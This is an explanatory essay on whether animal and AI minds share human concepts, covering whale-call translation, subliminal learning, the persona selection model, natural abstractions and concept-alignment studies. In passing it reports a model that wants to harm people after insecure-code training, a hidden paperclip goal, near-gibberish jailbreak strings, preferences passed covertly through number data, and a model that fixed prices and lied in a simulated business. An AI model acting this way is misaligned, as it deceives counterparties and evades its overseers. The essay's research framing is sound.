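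Sperm whales communicate in patterns of clicks, and nobody has a set of calls paired with English translations. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, ask when translation is possible without such pairs. They define a correct translation as what a mermaid fluent in both languages would give. Because whales find their way by sonar and English has few words for that sense, she might have to translate some calls as "(something about echolocation)". They add that a better description might be possible, because some people born blind understand verbs of seeing as well as sighted people do.

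One proposed method for translating whale calls considers a large family of possible translators and chooses the one whose English translations of the recorded calls are, taken together, the most plausible. A language model can estimate plausibility. GPT-3, for example, gave "The calf nursed from its mother" more than 1,000 times the probability of the same sentence with "father". The theory assumes that the family includes the correct translator and that the model's estimates cover the things whales would talk about.

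They illustrate the idea with Welsh. Suppose you know no Welsh but have these English and Welsh sentences, and you know that the two sets describe some of the same facts.

| Welsh | English |
|---|---|
| bwytaodd siarc siarc | sharks eat salmon |
| bwytaodd eog bennog | salmon eat herring |
| bwytaodd siarc eog | sharks eat sharks |
| | herring eat mysidacea |

The two columns are not in matching order, so sentences in the same row need not mean the same thing. *Bwytaodd* occurs in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". Only *siarc* occurs twice in one sentence, as "sharks" does in English, so those two should match. The other word that occurs with *siarc* is *eog*, which should mean "salmon", and that leaves *bennog* for "herring". You have also learned that the verb comes first.

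Goldwasser and colleagues generalise this to random networks of facts about which thing is related to which. They prove that, with at least 99% probability, the chosen translator's share of errors is at most

c × [log n / (α²d) + (1/α) × √(r log n / m)]

Here c is a constant, n is the number of things that English has words for, and r is the number that the unknown language has words for. d is the average number of facts about each thing, m is the number of recorded sentences, and α measures how far the two languages agree on the facts, from just above 0 to 1. More recordings reduce the second term but not the first, because two things with the same pattern of relations cannot be told apart however many sentences are recorded. The first term falls if the languages agree more or if there are more facts about each thing. If agreement halves, keeping the first term the same takes four times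 as many facts per thing.

A second model makes no assumptions about grammar and uses only the fact that neither language includes certain kinds of nonsense, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow". Suppose a tenth of all possible sentences are nonsense. A translator that mistranslates every call has roughly a 90% chance of avoiding nonsense each time. After 100 calls, about 27 in every million such translators would still have produced no nonsense, and after 200, fewer than one in a billion.

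Experiments with small artificial languages agreed with the theory, and richer languages were easier to translate. Much as in matching two sets of colours without their names, the pattern has to be distinctive enough that only one match fits. Goldwasser and colleagues did not test the method on whale calls. They conclude that translating an animal's signals may be feasible if the signals are complex enough, though it may turn out that no animal's are.

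Like Davidson's principle of charity, the method chooses the translation that makes the whales sound most sensible by human standards. If whales often said something that people would find absurd, those calls would count against the correct translator. A translator could also agree with the mermaid about every call and still leave us with a long list of remarks labelled "something about echolocation".

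### Ideas that any mind might find

Even minds that had never met might share some ideas. In "Communication with Alien Intelligence" (1985), the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky argued that any intelligence will eventually find certain ideas, such as arithmetic, because they are much simpler than any others that serve the same purpose. As evidence, he described a search that he and his student Daniel Bobrow had made through the simplest possible computer programs. Most of the first few thousand stopped, erased their data or looped. The few that did anything interesting all did a kind of counting, repeatedly making a string of symbols one symbol longer.

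Minsky assumed that every mind has limited resources and so tends to find simple ideas first, which seems reasonable. His argument also requires the same ideas to be simple for every mind. This is less certain, since a mind with different basic operations might find other ideas easier. Jan, the imaginary girl whose number words start again after "nine", has a system that differs from our arithmetic but is about as simple. AlphaZero had never seen a human game, yet it came to value chess pieces much as beginners' books do. This gives Minsky some support, although people had given AlphaZero the rules.

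If Minsky is right, a conversation with an alien could begin with numbers, but it is harder to say how far it could go from there. The mathematician Hans Freudenthal claimed that radio messages could convey mathematics, physics and even simple stories to any recipient who was sufficiently humanlike. Juba and Sudan object that "humanlike" depends on strong assumptions, including that a list of examples can convey every concept of interest. An alien could read a hundred examples of promises and generalise from them in a way that no human would.

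### When shared history is the channel

Developers can train two language models from identical copies of one network, a starting point no two people share. In "Subliminal Learning" (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed that a preference can pass between such models through data that never mentions it. They instructed a model to love owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and removed everything from its answers except correctly formatted numbers. They then trained a second copy of the model on the lists, without the instruction about owls. This copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before the training and about 60% afterwards. The effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different base models.

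An invented network with two adjustable weights, *a* and *b*, shows how this could happen. The teacher and the student are copies of this network, and both weights start at 1. The network answers a question about numbers with *a* + *b*, and its score for owls is *b*. If the teacher's *b* rises to 2, its answer to the number question becomes 3. Training the student to answer 3 as well raises both of its weights to 1.5, because they contribute equally to the answer. The student's owl score therefore rises from 1 to 1.5, although its training included nothing about owls. In a different network, the owl score might depend on a third weight that doesn't affect the number answer, so the same training would leave the score unchanged.

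Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this. If a teacher and student start with the same weights and the teacher's weights then change slightly, one small step of training on the teacher's output, whatever its subject, will not move the student away from the teacher. The owl-loving teacher had only received an instruction, with no change to its weights, so the proof explains that experiment indirectly at best.

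The effect is also fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained smaller models on 10,000 number lists for each animal. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. In one model, with the best size of addition, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when the test began with the same standard introduction as the training examples, which told the model its name and maker. Without the introduction, the share was only 12.9%.

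The effect was weak or absent when the addition was too small or too large, and it disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights. They suggest that at some sizes the student can match the teacher's numbers only through changes that also affect its preferences. But their title may be too strong, since Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't publish how it does this kind of training.

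The pair who shortened their description of a figure to four words also relied on a shared history, but an outsider could have asked them what they meant. A reader of the number lists would find nothing about owls to ask about. The student already had whatever concept of an owl it had learned in pretraining, and the lists changed how often it chose owls. The experiments did not test whether such lists could also give the student a new concept.

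## How far training on human text keeps a model's worldview human

The owl experiments suggest that a system's preferences can change while its concepts stay the same. This matters for language models because their internal concepts, the beliefs and character they show in conversation, and their goals could each be foreign to people while the other two are familiar. A swindler who poses as a doctor shares his patients' concepts and seems kind, but he wants their savings. AlphaZero has the same goal as any chess player, checkmate, but uses ideas that grandmasters had to learn from it.

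### The actress in the bar

The *If Anyone Builds It* article *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?* argues that learning to predict people doesn't make a network resemble them. Its example is an excellent actress who learns to predict what each drunk in a certain bar will say next. She has to know them as individuals, but she doesn't have to get drunk. Being drunk would make her predictions worse, because she might confuse Alice with Carol. If someone kept adjusting her brain to improve her predictions, an adjustment that made her drunk wouldn't last. Pretraining adjusts a network to improve its predictions in much the same way.

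People sometimes predict one another by sharing a feeling. To guess how an angry friend will act, you may let yourself become a little angry. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that this works because your brain is built like your friend's. A network starts out unlike any person, so it can't use its own reactions to predict a person's.

The argument is convincing about drunkenness, which makes thinking worse. But an actress who had to predict the next line of a mathematician's proof would have to do some mathematics. Predicting a person therefore sometimes involves doing what the person does, and the argument depends on whether caring about something is more like being drunk or doing mathematics. The actress in the comparison also had a life and wishes of her own before she entered the bar, whereas a network starts with random numbers, so anything behind the characters it plays must also have come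 from training.

None of this suggests that a model's concepts are foreign, since the actress needs to understand drunkenness very well. *If AIs are trained on human data*, from If Anyone Builds It, accepts that human data make human concepts more salient to an AI, but denies that the AI will therefore care about kindness or friendship as people do. It compares the effect to asking monkeys at typewriters for one act of *Hamlet* instead of all of Shakespeare, which is far more likely to succeed but still hopeless. The comparison assumes that human text narrows a model's possible aims very little, which is the point in dispute.

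It would count against the argument if the characters that a network predicts also changed what it did outside those roles.

### Characters learned from text

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes an explanation of why conversational models are human-like. All three researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. On their account, a network learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. Later training selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant, and users mainly talk to this character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah think it may be a mistake to attribute beliefs and wishes to the network, but reasonable to attribute them to the Assistant, as readers do with people in a novel.

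Their best evidence is that narrow training can have unexpectedly broad effects. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it began to express a desire to harm people. In another, a model trained to use archaic names for birds said that the United States had 38 states, which was true in the 1880s. The names have no bearing on the number of states, but someone who used them probably lived in the nineteenth century, and the model adopted that person's worldview along with the names. In a variant of the insecure-code experiment, the user asked for insecure code, and the training did not make the model malicious, since writing such code on request is weak evidence about the writer's character.

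Models also describe themselves as human. When asked why people crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. In this case, human text had left the model believing things about itself that are true only of people.

Even a goal that looks foreign to humans may come from human writing. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's answer with words about hiding a secret goal, the model completed the answer with the goal of making paperclips. This goal is a stock example in stories about AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's later training encouraged the model to give it.

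Researchers have also found evidence inside the networks. Some internal patterns that respond to sarcasm or secrecy in human writing make the Assistant sarcastic or secretive when researchers strengthen them. But Marks and colleagues warn that patterns from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those learned afterwards. Researchers may find mostly familiar patterns because those are the ones they can recognise.

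Behaviour unlike that of any person or fictional character would be evidence against the account, and there are some possible examples. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly worked out that 3 + 5 = 8, told the user this was incorrect, and then said it was true. Near-gibberish strings can make models comply with requests they would normally refuse. Hewitt and colleagues mention similar sensitivity to meaningless changes as one reason to doubt that larger models will come to understand the world as people do.

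Marks and colleagues reply that a novelist who thinks water boils at 50°C will write characters who think so too. In the same way, a network with limited abilities may portray a human-like character poorly. This reply is reasonable, but it could explain away almost any counterexample. It would be easier to test if it came with a prediction, for example that such oddities will become rarer as networks improve.

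### What might be behind the character

*The persona selection model*, Anthropic's summary of the theory, reports that human-like behaviour "appears to be the default" and that the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant without it. Whether the network has aims besides the Assistant's is still an open question. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. At the other, it is a "shoggoth" that plays the Assistant for its own inscrutable reasons. The name comes from the shapeless monsters in H. P. Lovecraft's stories.

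Other possibilities lie in between. Suppose developers reward a model for keeping users talking. It might learn to switch to whichever character holds a user's attention, and so pursue that goal even if none of its characters had it. People would still easily understand the goal.

One experiment tested whether the Assistant's preferences affect text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. If it landed heads, the user would ask for the probability of rolling a seven with two dice, and if it landed tails, for a program to help poison a city's water supply. When the model continued the user's message, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variations, it tended to favour the side that led to the task the Assistant preferred. Before its later training,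 the same network usually gave the two sides about equal chances.

So in the trained model, the line between the actress and her part is less sharp than the argument about the bar suggests. However, the preference that leaked out was one that any decent person would have. Marks and colleagues think their observations overall give little evidence for one view over another.

How human a model's worldview stays depends largely on how much new ability later training adds. If later training mostly brings out what the model already learned from text, human-like characters should explain most of what it does. Marks and colleagues cite mixed evidence. In one study, models struggled to learn ciphers that are rare in pretraining data, but in another, small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. Systems like AlphaGo Zero learned to pursue a goal from rewards alone, without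 any human characters to draw on.

Marks and colleagues expect their account to fit less well if developers train models for work that has no human template, such as running hundreds of factories directly from sensor readings. The account didn't seem to them to become less useful during 2025, when developers greatly expanded later training, but they didn't measure this. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, points out that if the character explains only part of what a model does, training the character may leave the rest unchanged.

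### A new kind of entity

Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, describe the values and character that Anthropic wants Claude to have. They expect Claude to reason with human concepts by default because it learned so much from human text. But they also call it a new kind of entity, different from both science-fiction robots and digital humans. It can lack lasting memory and run as many copies at once, so some human concepts might apply to it only in a modified form or not at all, and parts of its existence may need "entirely new frameworks".

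For example, when someone asks whether Claude remembers yesterday, "Claude" could mean a copy that took part in yesterday's conversation or one that didn't. A concept suited to this situation could be new to people, but they could probably define it in ordinary words, since they can already describe the situation. It might be harder to learn what follows from the concept, such as what one copy can fairly promise on behalf of the others.

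Anthropic trains Claude on this document, so it would prove little if Claude said it was a new kind of entity. A model that developed a concept of itself without such training would be more informative, if that concept predicted its behaviour better than the human one did. If researchers found internal patterns that drove Claude's reasoning but matched nothing people recognise, that would be evidence against the expectation that Claude reasons in human concepts.

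### Concepts that the world might favour

The natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect shared concepts even in a mind that has never read human text. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth set it out in "Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis" (2021). Consider the air in a car tyre. The position of each molecule affects its neighbours, but hardly any of this detail makes a difference further away. To predict how the car will handle, you need only a few numbers about the air, such as its pressure. In general terms,

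P(far | near) ≈ P(far | S(near))

Here "near" is the complete state of a system, such as the air, "far" is whatever happens at a distance from it, and S is a short summary. The formula means that the summary predicts distant events about as well as the full details would. Wentworth hypothesizes that most systems have such summaries, that human concepts are mostly summaries of this kind, and that many different minds would find the same ones.

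Machines might still find concepts that people have missed. Pressure, for example, was a good summary of the air before anyone had thought of it. People could probably learn such a concept, though, because it would be a short summary.

It would be evidence against the hypothesis if two systems predicted the same things equally well using largely unrelated summaries. Language models are poor subjects for this test because human concepts have already shaped the text they learn from. AlphaZero is a better subject, and its values for chess pieces were close to those in beginners' books. Studies of whether networks converge on one picture of the world give the hypothesis less support, since they found agreement mainly about broad categories.

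A summary is also useful only for some purposes. A driver can ignore the size of the air molecules in a tyre, but a chemist who designs tyre rubber has to know which molecules will leak through it. So minds with different tasks might form different concepts of the same world. Even if two minds shared all their concepts, they might want different things.

### How people and networks sort objects

Researchers can compare concepts by asking which of three objects is the odd one out. A program then looks for a set of dimensions, such as "animal" or "round", and scores each object on them so that the scores predict the choices. It measures how similar two objects are by multiplying their scores on each dimension and adding the products. The object left out of the most similar pair is the likely odd one out. These scores are invented:

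| | Person: animal | Person: red | Network: animal | Network: red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ladybird | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| dog | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| strawberry | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

For the person, the ladybird has a similarity of 9 to the dog and only 2 to the strawberry, so the strawberry is the odd one out. For the network, the figures are 1 and 9, so the dog is the odd one out. Both use the same two dimensions but weight them differently, so they differ in worldview more than in concepts.

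In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected 4.7 million of these choices about 1,854 objects from language models, some of which could also process images. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) identifies the models as ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, and reports that the 66 dimensions behind their choices were easy to interpret, such as "animal-related" and "fine-grained pattern". The dimensions corresponded well to those behind human choices and to activity in brain areas that respond to faces and places. Du and colleagues conclude that the models' concepts share fundamental similarities with people's but are not identical to them.

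Language alone can produce much of this agreement. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used representations from language models to predict people's choices among pictures. Guessing would get a third of the choices right, and people disagree too often for any method to be expected to predict more than about 68%. The models stayed below that limit and differed from people on visual dimensions. This fits the earlier evidence that text conveys less about how things look than about what they are.

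In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) found larger differences. They studied VGG-16, an older network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They used the numbers in one of its layers to calculate its choices for 20 million sets of three photographs, and compared these with 4.7 million human choices about the same 1,854 objects. The network's choices yielded 70 dimensions and the human choices yielded 68.

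Two experts judged whether each dimension was mainly about appearance or meaning, without knowing which dimensions came from people. Most of the human dimensions were about meaning, such as being related to food. The network and four others had more dimensions about appearance or a mixture of the two than people did.

The patterns of similarity in VGG-16 and in people correlated at 0.55, and the best-matched single dimensions at up to 0.80. Even some well-matched dimensions differed. One looked like "animal" when Mahner and colleagues examined its highest-scoring pictures, but the network gave some animals very low scores on it. It also gave high scores to cages and wire mesh, perhaps because its training included many photographs of animals behind wire. In a sizeable share of cases, the network and people picked the same odd one out for different reasons, so a network that gives the same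 answers as people may not share their concepts.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Du and colleagues asked models for judgements, and a model that has read what people write about objects may answer as people would. Mahner and colleagues instead analysed a network's internal activations, and their main network had learned only from labelled photographs.

*Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* compared vision networks with the same design, training pictures and random starting points. Some learned to predict category labels, while others learned to match a language model's representations. The second group matched human similarity judgements better. CLIP, which learned from pictures with captions, also relied less on appearance than the other networks that Mahner and colleagues tested, though still more than people do. Training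 on human language therefore seems to make a network's concepts more human.

### Whose worldview models pick up

Human text doesn't represent all people equally. In "Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?" (2023), Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared the answers of nine language models with those of 60 groups of Americans on about 1,500 survey questions. The models differed from the general public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ over climate change. Models trained further on human feedback tended towards the views of liberal and well-educated people. The models matched the views of some groups poorly, including people over 65 and widowed people.

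Esin Durmus and colleagues made a similar comparison across countries in "Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models" (2023). By default, their model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. When they asked it to answer as someone from another country, its answers moved closer to those of people there but sometimes reflected stereotypes.

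"Which Humans?" (2023), by Mohammad Atari and colleagues, also looked at how GPT groups things. A train can be paired with a bus because both are vehicles, or with tracks because it runs on them. People in different cultures tend to prefer different kinds of pairing, and GPT's choices were most like those of people in Western countries.

These models are old, and multiple-choice answers can change with the wording of a question, so the results are a poor guide to what current models will say. But they show that a model can be foreign to many people and still think like other humans. A villager whose language rarely appears online may find a model strange mainly because it resembles an American graduate.

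### When written reasoning becomes hard to read

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. If training rewards only a correct final answer, nothing requires the reasoning to stay readable. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in "DeepSeek-R1" (2025) that the reasoning of a model trained this way mixed languages and was hard to follow. Rewarding the model for keeping to one language made its reasoning more readable but slightly reduced its performance. The same year, Apollo Research and OpenAI published reasoning by OpenAI's model o3 that used words such as "disclaim" and "illusions" in puzzling ways.

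Researchers use "neuralese" for reasoning in a private language that people can't understand. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether their account rules it out. The reasoning should stay readable if the network treats it as the Assistant's own thoughts, but there is less reason to expect this if the network treats it only as a calculation that helps to produce the Assistant's answer.

Odd wording alone is not evidence of odd concepts. A British doctor who writes "SOB 2/7" means the patient has been short of breath for two days. When Gemma used "lack" in a strange way, the word turned out to mean an answer should be brief. Ordinary wording can also mislead, because a model may use a familiar word for a category that differs from the human one.

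Researchers could test this by rewriting a model's reasoning in plain English and having the model continue from there. If its answers stayed just as accurate, the odd words were probably only shorthand. If its answers became less accurate, the plain version might have left out something the odd words expressed, or the translator might have misunderstood them.

### Where there is evidence of foreignness

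The evidence is strongest for foreign concepts, but most of it comes from systems that didn't learn from human text. AlphaZero had chess ideas that grandmasters lacked, and VGG-16 had a category that included both cages and many animals. In language models, researchers have found differences in detail and in what the models treat as relevant, but they have not yet found a clear example of a concept that people lack.

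The beliefs and character that models show in conversation are mostly human, and sometimes too human, as in the blazer example. Their strangest behaviour looks more like malfunction than a coherent foreign outlook.

The case that a model could have aims foreign to humans rests mainly on argument. The troubling aims that Marks and colleagues report are familiar from humans. In a simulated business, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 fixed prices with competitors and lied in negotiations to cut its costs. The lack of a clear example of a foreign aim is only weak reassurance, because a system with such an aim could talk and act just like one with human aims until it met a situation in which the two aims required different actions.
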